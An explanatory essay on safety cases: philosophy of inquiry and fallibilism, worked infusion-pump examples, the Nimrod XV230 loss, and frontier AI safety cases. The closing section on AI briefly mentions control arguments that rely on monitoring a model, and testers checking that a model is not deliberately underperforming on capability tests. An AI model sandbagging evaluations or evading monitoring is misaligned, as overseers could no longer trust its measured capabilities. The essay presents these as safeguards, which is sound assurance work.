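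Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report says. That is possible in general, but a risk reported as one in a billion can't be much lower. Another is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. A third is that no argument is certain, so the demand can't be met. They agree that no argument is certain, but reply that independent arguments can reduce the doubt, as the layers of the black hole argument do.

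Nobody should take a risk estimate of one in a billion at face value. The case against the collider is weaker, because it depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which it leaves open. Most flaws would not make a disaster likely. If someone found a mistake in the work on white dwarfs, the two other reasons for thinking the collider safe would still stand. A defender could use this to argue for a figure well below 0.15%, but would have to consider whether one mistake about gravity could undermine all three reasons at once.

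For most safety cases, the correction matters much less. If the maker calculated a 10% chance that a pump would need repair within a year, a one-in-a-million correction would barely change that estimate.

### Objections nobody has thought of

An author can't work out the chance of an unknown flaw in her argument by examining it more closely. Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can allow for a mistake in one of its parts, for example by offering a second route to the same conclusion. But it can't fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a higher-level argument, which could also be wrong.

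She can get a figure from outside the argument by counting how often similar arguments have failed. Retraction rates provide one for scientific papers, and Rushby's ten approved systems provide one for software. Such a figure includes objections that nobody had thought of, since the recorded failures also surprised the people who made those arguments. Like the count of hazards missed on earlier pumps, it is only as reliable as the record and the resemblance between the old systems and the new one.

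The regress is less troublesome here than it might be. In Ord and colleagues' example, doubt about the report raises the estimated risk a thousandfold, to one in a million. They then apply the same reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong, the estimate falls only tenfold, to about one in ten million.

A figure for unknown objections can help the hospital decide whether to use the pump today, but the hospital can't use it to dismiss an objection someone raises later. If an engineer reports that the tubing softens in hot rooms, the hospital has to find out how hot its rooms get rather than reply that its 8% allowance for unknown objections already covers the problem.

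## Accepting a conclusion while continuing to question it

Someone who makes an open-ended case tells the hospital that the pump is safe enough and then keeps asking whether it is. This looks inconsistent. If she already knows the answer, she has nothing left to find out, and if she doesn't, it seems she shouldn't tell a hospital to connect a patient.

### Friedman's argument that belief closes a question

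In *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), Jane Friedman gives a four-step argument that people should not believe an answer to a question they are still inquiring into.

1. An inquirer must be trying to find something out. An actor who shadows a detective to prepare for a role may knock on all the same doors without investigating anything. He lacks what Friedman calls an "interrogative attitude", such as curiosity or wondering.
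2. This attitude makes no sense in someone who is fully aware of believing a complete answer. Suppose an enemy plants false memories in the mind of Inspector Morse, the fictional Oxford detective, so that he is convinced he shot a doctor. He questions witnesses as usual to avoid suspicion, but he isn't wondering who killed her. He is only pretending to, even though his belief is false.
3. If we can't make sense of anyone knowingly holding two attitudes together, that is evidence that the attitudes are incoherent, as when someone believes a statement and its opposite. People ought to avoid incoherent combinations.
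4. So people ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it.

Friedman adds that "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor" sounds very bad. "The pump is safe enough, but I wonder whether it is" sounds no better.

The rule permits some further inquiry. Friedman lets people double-check a belief if they suspend it while they do so. They may also keep the belief and collect more evidence for someone else's benefit, as when a technician repeats the bench tests only because a regulator wants to watch. The rule doesn't apply to mere confidence, however high. If four fair coins have landed out of sight, I should be about 94% confident that they didn't all come up heads, but I can still wonder whether they did. Similarly, a manufacturer that is 99% confident that its pump is safe, but doesn't outright believe it, can keep inquiring.

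There is also a practical reason for the rule. People tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe and explain away the rest, so Friedman suggests that someone who inquires into a question while believing an answer to it will probably do it badly. A hospital would be unwise to let the person most convinced that the pump is safe investigate complaints about it.

### The case for double-checking

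Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that people can know something and sensibly check it at the same time. A good student solves an equation, gets *x* = 15, and substitutes 15 back in to make sure. A biologist who knows from light microscopy that blood platelets contain certain dense bodies looks for them again with an electron microscope, which relies on different physical processes and so guards against different errors. Woodard says such people want something beyond knowledge, such as certainty or a belief that is more likely to survive new evidence. If Friedman were right, checking would force careful people to give up knowledge that careless people keep.

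Arianna Falbo gives the example of a surgeon who knows from her patient's file that she must remove the left kidney, but asks a colleague to confirm it a few hours before the operation. In *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, Falbo proposes a weaker rule than Friedman's: people should not inquire into a question if it is rational for them to be sure that they would learn nothing useful about it. This rule would almost never require the pump's maker to stop testing, since the maker could hardly be sure that it would learn nothing useful from another test. Falbo offers the rule only as a minimum condition, so it can't be used to decide whether a test is worth running.

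A defender of Friedman can reply that the surgeon is seeking confirmation that it is the left kidney, not asking whether it is. That may describe her state of mind accurately. But in safety work, a check is valuable only if the person making it would act on an unwelcome result. However we describe her attitude beforehand, the surgeon has to stop and look again if the colleague says "right" instead of "left".

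Both sides would let the pump's engineer run the same checks. They disagree about whether she still believes the pump is safe while she runs them. This matters to a hospital that relies on her belief, because it can't disconnect every patient each time she suspends that belief.

### Belief and acceptance

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes belief from acceptance. Belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, from an inkling to a feeling of certainty, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. Keith Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* quotes Cohen's definition of accepting a statement as having a policy of using it as a premise "for deciding what to do or think in a particular context".

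People can believe a claim without relying on it, or rely on it without believing it. McKaughan and Elliott (2015), in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science*, borrow an example from Frankish in which I believe that the gun in my desk is unloaded, and someone offers me a small sum to point it at a person I love and pull the trigger. I can reasonably refuse to rely on my belief. Conversely, a rescue team may keep searching a collapsed mine on the premise that the miners are alive, without good reason to believe it.

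Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, points out that a person can reasonably accept a statement in one context and not in another. A ward manager planning tomorrow's infusions can take as a premise that the pump is safe enough. An investigator reading a nurse's report of an overdose can't, because she would be assuming the answer to her own question. An engineer deciding whether to remove the over-rate alarm can't either. One person might do all three jobs in a day and accept the claim only while doing the first.

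This seems to remove the inconsistency. "We are treating the pump as safe enough while we look into whether it is" sounds normal. Friedman says her argument also applies to acceptance that is much the same as ordinary belief, and that other kinds need separate examination. Cohen's kind passes the test she uses for belief, since a person can knowingly follow a policy while wondering whether its premise is true.

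Acceptance still needs evidence, or a maker could "accept" that its pump was safe while privately expecting it to kill someone. Philosophers of science have argued about who should decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner held in 1953 that scientists can't accept a hypothesis without making that value judgement themselves. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that they should report a probability and let other people decide whether to accept the hypothesis. Jeffrey's proposal suits safety cases well, because the maker can report its confidence and the hospital can decide whether to accept that the pump is safe. But Rudner thought that choosing the probability also involves value judgements. A maker that reports 99% confidence has already decided that its evidence for that figure is good enough to report.

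### The dogmatism puzzle

Suppose the engineer doesn't merely accept that the pump is safe enough but knows it. She could then reason as follows.

1. If the pump is safe enough, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading.
2. I know that the pump is safe enough, so I know that any such evidence is misleading.
3. I may ignore evidence that I know to be misleading.
4. So I may ignore every report of an overdose from now on.

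Saul Kripke raised this puzzle in a lecture, and Gilbert Harman published it in 1973 with an answer. Harman pointed out that people can lose knowledge by learning more. Before any report arrives, the engineer may be right that a report against the pump would mislead her. After reading one, she may no longer know that the pump is safe, in which case she has lost the premise she needed to dismiss the report.

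As an invented example, suppose the engineer is 99% sure that the pump has no flaw, and a ward then reports an overdose. There is a 50% chance of such a report if the pump has a flaw and a 2% chance if it doesn't, because nurses sometimes misread a chart. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw rises from 1% to about 20%. The dogmatist is partly right, because the report is still probably a false alarm, but a 20% chance of a flaw is far too high for the hospital to ignore.

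Harman's answer doesn't stop the engineer from deciding today never to open the reports. Recent papers have revived this part of the problem. *Dogmatism & Inquiry* traces it to the popular view that inquiry aims at knowledge. Someone who already knows the answer has achieved that aim, and new evidence might mislead her into losing what she knows, so she seems to have a duty to avoid that evidence. Brown, in *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism*, distinguishes this problem from the older puzzle and rejects several proposed solutions.

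Whatever the general solution, the argument has little force for a safety case. The hospital wants the engineer to prevent overdoses, and keeping her knowledge is useful only if it helps her do that. Her evidence can't rule out a flaw, so if she leaves the reports unopened, she keeps her confidence but gives up a useful chance to protect patients.

The puzzle also bears on Rushby's remark that "nuisance" objections become easier to discard as a case nears completion. His reason is that the file already contains answers to them. A dogmatist would instead argue that an objection must be a nuisance because the case is nearly complete.

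A team that discards an objection should be able to point to the entry that answers it and check that the answer still holds. After the night-shift audit, for example, the ward survey no longer answered the objection about keying errors.

### Fallible knowledge of safety

Fallibilists think that we can know things without being certain of them. Charles Sanders Peirce, an early fallibilist, defined truth as what people would tend to believe if they investigated without end. Rushby sees this as the same idea as indefeasibility, which other philosophers reached independently some 50 years later. Russell complained that Peirce's definition confused what is true with how people find out, but Rushby finds it interesting for that reason.

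On Peirce's definition, a final safety case would state what people would come to believe if they investigated forever. The pump's maker has investigated for only a year or two, so it couldn't tell whether it had written one. Someone writing an open-ended case can agree with Russell that a hazard is real before anyone investigates it, and still use Peirce's definition as a reminder that the evidence so far may not settle the matter.

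Karl Popper asked in 1934 how scientists can test a theory when they could also question every test result. He answered that they stop at simple test statements, such as "the display read 5.00 grams", which they decide to accept. Their experience can prompt the decision but can't prove the statement, and anyone who doubts it can test it further. He compared the decision to a jury's verdict, and science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the building for now, although the piles haven't reached solid ground.

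Critics have objected that a decision justifies nothing by itself, since a team could decide to accept the readings it liked. Popper relied on other people being free to test those readings. The pump's maker can do better by giving a reason for stopping where it does, such as the records showing that the balance displayed the right weight every day. The inspector may still question the records, but the maker's stopping point is not arbitrary.

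In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) apply fallibilism to safety cases. They argue that someone who uses a good safety case to claim that a system is safe is claiming to know it, and that this knowledge is fallible. In their view, a person knows that a system is safe if it is safe and she believes so through a process that reliably produces true beliefs. But safety cases use informal arguments, which seldom establish anything with certainty, so even a well-supported claim can be false.

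Kaas and Habli's main example is an AI system that predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Developers can't fully specify or interpret its behavior, and a hospital in Tokyo might use a system trained on patients in London. Kaas and Habli conclude that infallible knowledge of such a system's safety is impossible in practice.

They also separate the facts about a system from the standard it has to meet. Engineers can measure whether a lift's cables will bear a hundred times the heaviest load. Whether that is enough is a value judgement, which has to be made before anyone can claim the lift is safe enough. A hospital might therefore reopen the pump's case without new evidence about the pump, because it had decided patients deserved a stricter standard.

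If a safety claim is a claim to knowledge, Friedman's rule would require anyone who makes it to stop inquiring or put her belief on hold. But Kaas and Habli want people to keep scrutinizing safety claims. They could side with Woodard and say that people can know something and check it at the same time. Or they could say that the hospital accepts the claim, in Cohen's sense, and leave open whether everyone involved believes it. The second option is safer for a case that has to satisfy people who disagree about the pump. It also avoids the awkward result that, if the claim turns out to be false, nobody ever knew it, however good the evidence was.

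### When another test is not worth its price

None of these philosophers' ideas so far gives the maker a rule for when to stop testing. Peirce began to address this problem in 1879 with his theory of the economy of research, which compared the usefulness of reducing an error with the cost of doing so. A simple version of this comparison works for the pump.

Suppose a certain flaw would cost £100 million in harm and compensation, and the maker thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the pump has it. A test costs £100,000 and finds the flaw 40% of the time if it is there. The value of a test is the loss it can be expected to prevent:

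value of a test = chance of the flaw × chance that the test finds it × loss

For the first test this is 0.005 × 0.4 × £100 million, or £200,000, which is twice the price. If the test finds nothing, the maker revises the chance of a flaw by Bayes' rule:

new chance = (0.005 × 0.6) / (0.005 × 0.6 + 0.995) ≈ 0.0030

The maker then repeats the calculation for the next test.

| Test | Chance of the flaw beforehand | Value of the test | Price | Chance of the flaw if the test finds nothing |
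|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50% | £200,000 | £100,000 | 0.30% |
| Second | 0.30% | £120,000 | £100,000 | 0.18% |
| Third | 0.18% | £72,000 | £100,000 | 0.11% |

The maker should run two tests and, if both are clean, stop. Another test is worth its price only if the chance of a flaw is above 0.25%, and after two clean tests it is about 0.18%. The expected loss is still roughly £180,000, which is more than the price of a test, but a third test would remove only 40% of that loss, or about £72,000, which is less than its price. Planning a third and fourth test together would not be worthwhile either, because the fourth would be worth even less than the third.

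The answer depends on several assumptions:

- Each test has a fresh 40% chance of finding the flaw. If the second test has the same blind spots as the first, it is worth much less than £120,000.
- The tests give no false alarms, and the maker can fix any flaw they find before it does harm, at negligible cost.
- Testing causes no costly delay. If patients are waiting for a better pump, the real price of a test is higher.
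- The £100 million includes harm to patients as well as the maker's own costs. A maker that counted only a £20 million bill for compensation would find that even the first test was worth just £40,000.
- People are willing to weigh a small chance of a large loss by multiplying the two. A regulator might reasonably demand more caution when the loss includes deaths.

The 0.5% is also a judgement, and someone could ask for the evidence behind it, but the result isn't very sensitive to the exact figure. If the maker had started from 1%, a third test would have been worth running but a fourth would not.

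The calculation settles the decision about testing, but it doesn't show whether the pump has the flaw. The maker is what Friedman calls "at rest" about that question, meaning that it is no longer inquiring but hasn't found the answer. Friedman thinks inquirers want more than this, because they opened the question in order to answer it. The maker can accept being at rest, provided it is ready to resume inquiring when one of the figures changes.

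A new kind of test that found the flaw 90% of the time would be worth about £160,000, even after two clean tests. Suppose a ward reported an overdose, and the report were as strong as the one in the dogmatism example, which was 25 times more likely if the pump had a flaw than if it did not. The chance of a flaw would then rise from 0.18% to about 4.3%, and the third test would be worth about £1.7 million.

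### Holding someone to a provisional claim

A regulator might object that an inquiry that never ends lets everyone avoid responsibility. If every conclusion is provisional, the maker can respond to an accident by saying it never claimed to be certain, and to each complaint by saying it is still investigating. The author of a bounded case has at least made a definite claim, and if it proves false, everyone can see who was wrong.

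The objection applies to a case that someone can quietly rewrite, but a provisional claim can be as definite as any other. Suppose the maker signs a statement on 1 March that the pump is safe enough for adult wards, and attaches the evidence and the remaining doubt. If the maker withdraws the claim in July, the regulator can still check whether the evidence available in March supported the signed statement. In the case of the night-shift audit, it would have, because the survey had found almost no keying errors. If the maker had received complaints from nurses in February and left them out, the available evidence would not have supported the statement.

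Cohen's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it strengthens this reply. It is hard to blame people for beliefs they hold involuntarily, and even harder to prove what they believed. Accepting a claim, however, is a voluntary act that a named person can perform on a given date. The regulator can hold that person to the resulting commitments, including a promise to compensate patients if the claim proves false, whether or not they believed it.

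An open-ended case also makes the maker more accountable. A maker that presents a bounded case has said that nothing further needs to be examined, which gives it an excuse not to read later reports. If it has promised to read them, a regulator can identify an unread report as a failure before anyone gets hurt. For this to work, the maker has to say in advance which findings would make it withdraw the pump and how long it may spend investigating a complaint while patients are still connected. Otherwise it could investigate every serious objection for years without ever having to admit that the case had failed.

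## Safety cases that are revised while the system is in use

The Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 had a safety case, completed eighteen months earlier. The aircraft had just refuelled in mid-air. Fuel probably overflowed through a valve, ran back along the fuselage and met a pipe carrying very hot air. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, nothing had broken, because the valve and the pipe were both working as designed.

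### How the Nimrod case came to be signed

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts of the case, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the official inquiry's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The two figures can't be added because a hazard could be both, as was Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe.

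At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's staff nevertheless gave the impression that they had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint presentation. QinetiQ signed without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then worked through the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

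People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected the safety case in minutes. It listed a nonexistent fire detection and suppression system in the area around the pipe. It also described the pipe as being in use only when the engines started, although crews used it throughout the flight. But hardly anyone at the Nimrods' base knew the safety case existed, and the only computer with full access to it was at a BAE site.

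When BAE presented the work as complete, it was claiming structural completeness, meaning that no hazard on the list was still open. Anyone could have shown that this was false by counting the open entries. By signing, the ministry also claimed that the case was sufficient for crews to keep flying. When the project team later called H73 tolerable, it closed that branch, so the case became structurally more complete although nobody understood the hazard any better.

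Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but having the armed services and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case, maintained throughout its life. He proposed calling it a "risk case", because the name "safety case" encouraged people to assume safety. The MAA External Audit Panel records that an independent Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases but rejected them.

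### Leveson's criticism and the missing evidence

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who created the STPA method of hazard analysis, advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people were then proposing safety cases as the remedy, and she argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In a mailing-list post titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she put confirmation bias first among her reasons. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

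Her other main criticism, in Hawkins's summary, is that engineers often write the case after they have finished the design. Acting on a serious objection is expensive by then, so there is more pressure to explain it away. The Nimrod fits both criticisms. It had flown for more than 30 years before anyone wrote its case, and the people involved assumed that it was "safe anyway".

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". The consultant Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". Drilling at sea is dangerous under any rules, so we can't tell what the safety cases contributed by comparing it with a safer industry. The fall in British offshore accidents after Piper Alpha is no better evidence that safety cases work.

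Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible danger and that the evidence for the value of safety cases is "weak", even though they work at the University of York, where GSN comes from. The main study they found, which NASA published in 2017, relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which people described their own practice. They call the reports of successful big projects little more than detailed anecdotes.

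Better evidence would be hard to get. Habli and colleagues sketch a study that compares three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a hazard log, and the documents that the existing software standard requires. Researchers would count software-related safety events over five years. But companies rarely share such data, and managers are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice. Serious events are also rare. If each of two fleets has one serious event every ten years on average, there is a 37% chance that neither will have one during the five-year study.

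Because evidence is lacking, Leveson's criticism has not been refuted as a description of much practice, and it is unclear whether safety cases do better or worse than the alternatives. Methods for keeping cases up to date also lack evidence, and the reasons for using them are mostly arguments about how they ought to help.

Hawkins answers Leveson by having safety case authors look for objections while they can still change the design. After adding each level of the argument, they ask what could defeat it. They can rebut the objection, change the system or the argument, show why the disputed part deserves confidence, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor it.

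The last two responses affect what a safety case can contain when someone signs it. One objection to Hawkins's insulin pump is that hospitals may not use it as the manual describes. He answers it partly with audits of real use, but hospitals can't be audited until they have the pumps. Before the first patient uses a pump, that branch of the argument has to end in an assumption and a plan for checking it.

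### Claims tied to indicators

Engineers begin a through-life safety case during design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases" as a way to put this idea into practice. UL 4600 takes a similar approach for self-driving cars by requiring safety performance indicators, which serve as warning signs. Wagner and Carlan distinguish these indicators from ordinary evidence, which engineers generally collect before an assessment to support a claim.

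An author who wants to connect a claim to events in service has several things to settle before the system goes into use:

1. She chooses a claim or assumption that events could prove wrong, and writes down what those events would look like.
2. She chooses an indicator, which is something that people or software can count.
3. She sets a threshold. If the count reaches it, the claim is open again, whatever anyone thinks of the explanation.
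4. She names the person who must investigate, with a deadline.
5. She decides what happens to the system in the meantime. Hawkins mentions temporary restrictions and a complete halt, and Wagner and Carlan mention grounding a fleet of vehicles.
6. She records which other claims depend on this one, so that whoever revises the case knows how far the damage extends.

Indicators can be lagging or leading. A lagging indicator counts harm or something close to it, such as crashes and near misses, and usually belongs to a claim near the top of the case. A leading indicator counts faults that might later cause harm, such as sensor failures, and belongs to a claim lower down. Engineers can start measuring leading indicators in simulation, but they need to check whether the indicators predict accidents.

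### A trigger on the ward

The maker of the hospital pump assumes that the nurse enters the rate the doctor prescribed. Nurses on every ward sometimes enter the wrong rate, so suppose a more careful version of the safety case allows one wrong rate in 2,000 infusions. If the hospital gives 500 infusions a day and a computer compares each entered rate with the prescription, the computer would find an average of 1.75 errors a week at the permitted error rate.

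The hospital has to choose how many errors in one week will lead it to review the assumption. The table assumes that errors are independent.

| Threshold | False alarms, if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of an alarm in any one week, if the true rate is 1 in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 errors | About one week in 10 | 97% |
| 6 errors | About one week in 110 | 87% |
| 10 errors | Practically never | 38% |

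The hospital chooses six. One Monday, the computer reports nine errors for the previous week.

1. The assumption becomes unsupported. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, so do the overdose subclaim and the top claim that the pump is safe enough.
2. The hospital's medication safety officer, whom the case names, has one day to find out whether the errors are real. Doctors might have changed some prescriptions by telephone, for example.
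3. The pumps stay in use meanwhile, but a second nurse checks every rate. If the true error rate is 1 in 400 and she catches nine errors in ten, only 1 infusion in 4,000 will run at a wrong rate, which is within the limit.
4. The maker has 30 days to propose a permanent repair. It changes the software so that the pump asks for confirmation of any rate outside the drug's normal range. The proof about the controller still holds because the controller hasn't changed, but the maker has to test the new keypad code.
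5. The officer signs a new, dated version of the case and keeps the old one. If there is no new version after 30 days, the hospital withdraws the pumps, so nobody can keep them in use by investigating forever.

The same indicator could miss the problem that the audit of night shifts found. Suppose nurses start 100 of the 500 daily infusions at night and mistype one rate in 400, while the day shift makes almost no mistakes. The night shift then makes 1.75 errors a week, the number the case allows for the whole hospital. The count looks normal, although patients at night face five times the permitted risk.

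Counting the nights separately would reveal this, but more slowly, because there are fewer infusions to count. With a threshold of five night-time errors in four weeks, the hospital would have an 83% chance of noticing within the first four weeks. But somebody would first have to suspect that nights were different. Hawkins notes more generally that monitors are effective only if people know what to monitor, so indicators protect better against wrong estimates than against hazards nobody has imagined. To catch those hazards, the hospital still depends on nurses who report anything odd and on someone who reads the reports.

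### The work of keeping a case current

More indicators also mean more alarms. If a case has 100 indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, staff will face at least one false alarm in 63% of weeks. The safety case file also grows. Hawkins wants authors to keep every objection and its answer, but warns that showing them all would soon overwhelm readers and hide the main argument. He suggests keeping them in a separate view that readers can switch on. This makes the diagram easier to read, but someone still has to assess each new report.

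Software can help to find which claims in an argument a change affects, and Wagner and Carlan want it to do this automatically. Deciding whether those claims still hold is a different task. Hawkins's paper does not cover how to assess a change, and he asks only that people record their reasons and have them reviewed. On the ward, a program could mark the assumption about keying as unsupported, but someone who knew the ward would have to ask whether tired nurses would soon press "confirm" without reading the message.

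Organisations also lack a common vocabulary. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) complain that nobody can compare safety claims across organisations without one, because two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim". The hospital would have a similar problem if it bought pumps from two makers, and the first counted a keying error only once the infusion had started while the second counted one whenever a nurse pressed a wrong key. The second maker's pump could look more dangerous even if it was safer.

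This effort is easier to justify for some systems than others. Lee and colleagues say that in traditional engineering the argument stays largely the same until the next design change or certification cycle, whereas suppliers may update an AI model without telling its users. A pump's maker could reasonably use indicators to monitor a few assumptions about the ward and check the claims about sterile tubing only periodically.

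### When the first failure is the disaster

Monitoring works on the ward because most keying errors do little harm, and the hospital can learn from nine of them. It works badly if the first event anyone counts is the catastrophe. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, described the Nimrod's last minutes. The crew received two warnings within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, carried out the emergency drills and turned towards Kandahar airfield. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning. In Haddon-Cave's view, the crew could no longer be saved by the time that warning sounded.

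Leading indicators could have given much more time. The safety case estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, but by 2006 operational Nimrods were leaking once a fortnight. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to leak that often. In November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which the review said should have been a "wake-up call". If anyone had linked these events to the claims they contradicted, the case would have been reopened well before September 2006.

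Even a good leading indicator helps only if people act on it early. Suppose a hidden flaw produces nine near misses for every disaster, in random order. The chance that the first event is a near miss is 90%. If the operator waits for six near misses before acting, the chance that all six come before a disaster is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The threshold of six that suited the ward would be reckless here. The operator should stop the system after one near miss and accept that this will mean more false alarms.

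Some flaws give no warning before they cause an accident. Putting a system into service in small stages exposes fewer people at first, but doesn't make a given accident less severe. If one failure could destroy a city, the safety case has to justify running the system before any operational evidence exists, and a promise to revise the case later adds almost nothing to that justification.

### One-off approval, expiry dates and continuing duties

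The law can also determine whether anyone has to revisit a safety argument. In the United States, a type certificate, which approves the design of an aircraft, normally stays in force until its holder surrenders it or the regulator suspends or revokes it. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, a certificate lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer must then seek a renewal. In British military aviation, the Military Aviation Authority's Regulatory Article 1205 requires the responsible organisations to establish a safety case for each air system and maintain it throughout the system's life.

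| Form of approval | Example | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | US aircraft type certificate | The approval continues. |
| With an expiry date | EU medical device certificate under the 2017 rules | The approval lapses. |
| Continuing duty | British military air system safety case | The system may still be in use, but the responsible organisation is in breach of its duty. |

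None of these regimes is a pure example of its type. American regulators can ground an aircraft without waiting for its certificate to end, as they did with the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and European manufacturers have to monitor their devices between renewals. Still, after a one-off approval the regulator has to act first and needs a reason to stop the system, whereas when an approval expires the maker has to justify continuing.

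An expiry date suits knowledge that accumulates slowly, such as how plastic ages, but it is a poor safeguard against problems that emerge suddenly. If keying errors began to rise in the third month of a five-year certificate, the renewal would be 57 months away. A continuing duty to revise the safety case covers those months. Lord Cullen had this in mind after Piper Alpha when he described the safety case as "part of a continuing dialogue" between operator and regulator.

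However, a continuing duty sets no deadline that would make neglect obvious. An operator can leave the case unrevised for years while calling it a living document. Regulators can reduce this danger by also requiring reviews at fixed intervals. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation does this, and its guidance links both the production and the periodic review of safety cases to conditions in the site's licence. The pump's hospital could similarly require a full review every two years, even if no indicator had reached its threshold.

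## Safety cases for frontier AI models

The pump's maker decided what the pump should do before building it. Lee and colleagues point out that developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often discover what a model can do only after training it. A safety case for a frontier model therefore relies heavily on tests done after training.

### How safety cases reached AI developers

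In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers argue that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer might have to argue that the chance is below 0.1%. The claim covers only a "deployment window", the period for which the system will operate in a stated setting, and regulators would have to reassess the system before extending the window. Auditors would monitor the system during the window and revoke its certificate if new evidence invalidated the case.

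Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds. The examples in the last column apply them to cyberattacks.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. | It can't break into a well-defended network. |
| Control | The model could not cause one, given the measures around it. | Monitoring would stop an attack in time. |
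| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended. | It refuses to help attackers, however they ask. |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe. | A trusted AI system has reviewed the model and approved it. |

They expected developers to start with inability and move down the list as models became more capable.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety cases from the "safety frameworks" that 16 companies had by then promised to publish. A framework is a company's policy for all its models. It might require extra safeguards for any model that passes a certain test. A safety case concerns one model, and if that model fails the test, the safety case's author must also explain why it is safe enough without the extra safeguards.

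Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a built-in limit. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and software tools, and for some further training. Once the model has used up these allowances, the developer must write a new case. The sketch requires the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in 10 million, which no test of a model could show directly.

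The idea spread quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, started a research programme on them in 2024. Feakins and colleagues note that two influential international reports on AI safety take their definitions from Clymer and Buhl.

### An argument that a model can't do serious harm by cyberattack

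The best worked-out example of an inability argument is in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). Its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate numerical thresholds reliably. A developer would fill in the template as follows.

1. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones.
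2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
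3. The developer chooses "proxy tasks", which are practical tests that should predict the real ability. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters in a target system. Experiments with people of known skill set the pass mark.
4. The developer runs the tests and finds that the model does no better than an apprentice would.
5. The developer argues that the testers got the best out of the model. They gave it good tools and trained it further on worked examples, and it was not deliberately underperforming.

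Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has imagined. The developer therefore offers evidence that it will watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. The template combines a bounded argument about familiar attacks with an open-ended argument about novel ones.

A developer that lets people download its model can't take the copies back, so the open-ended part of a safety case is not available to it. Goemans and colleagues say such a release may need more foresight and a more future-proof analysis of risks, which brings the developer closer to having to write a bounded case.

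Goemans and colleagues state their side-claims openly. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, which is true by definition. Another, which they assume without evidence, is that the developer has identified all the key reasons a test might understate a model's ability. The branch is structurally complete, but a reviewer has no grounds for thinking its coverage is complete. Goemans and colleagues describe this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

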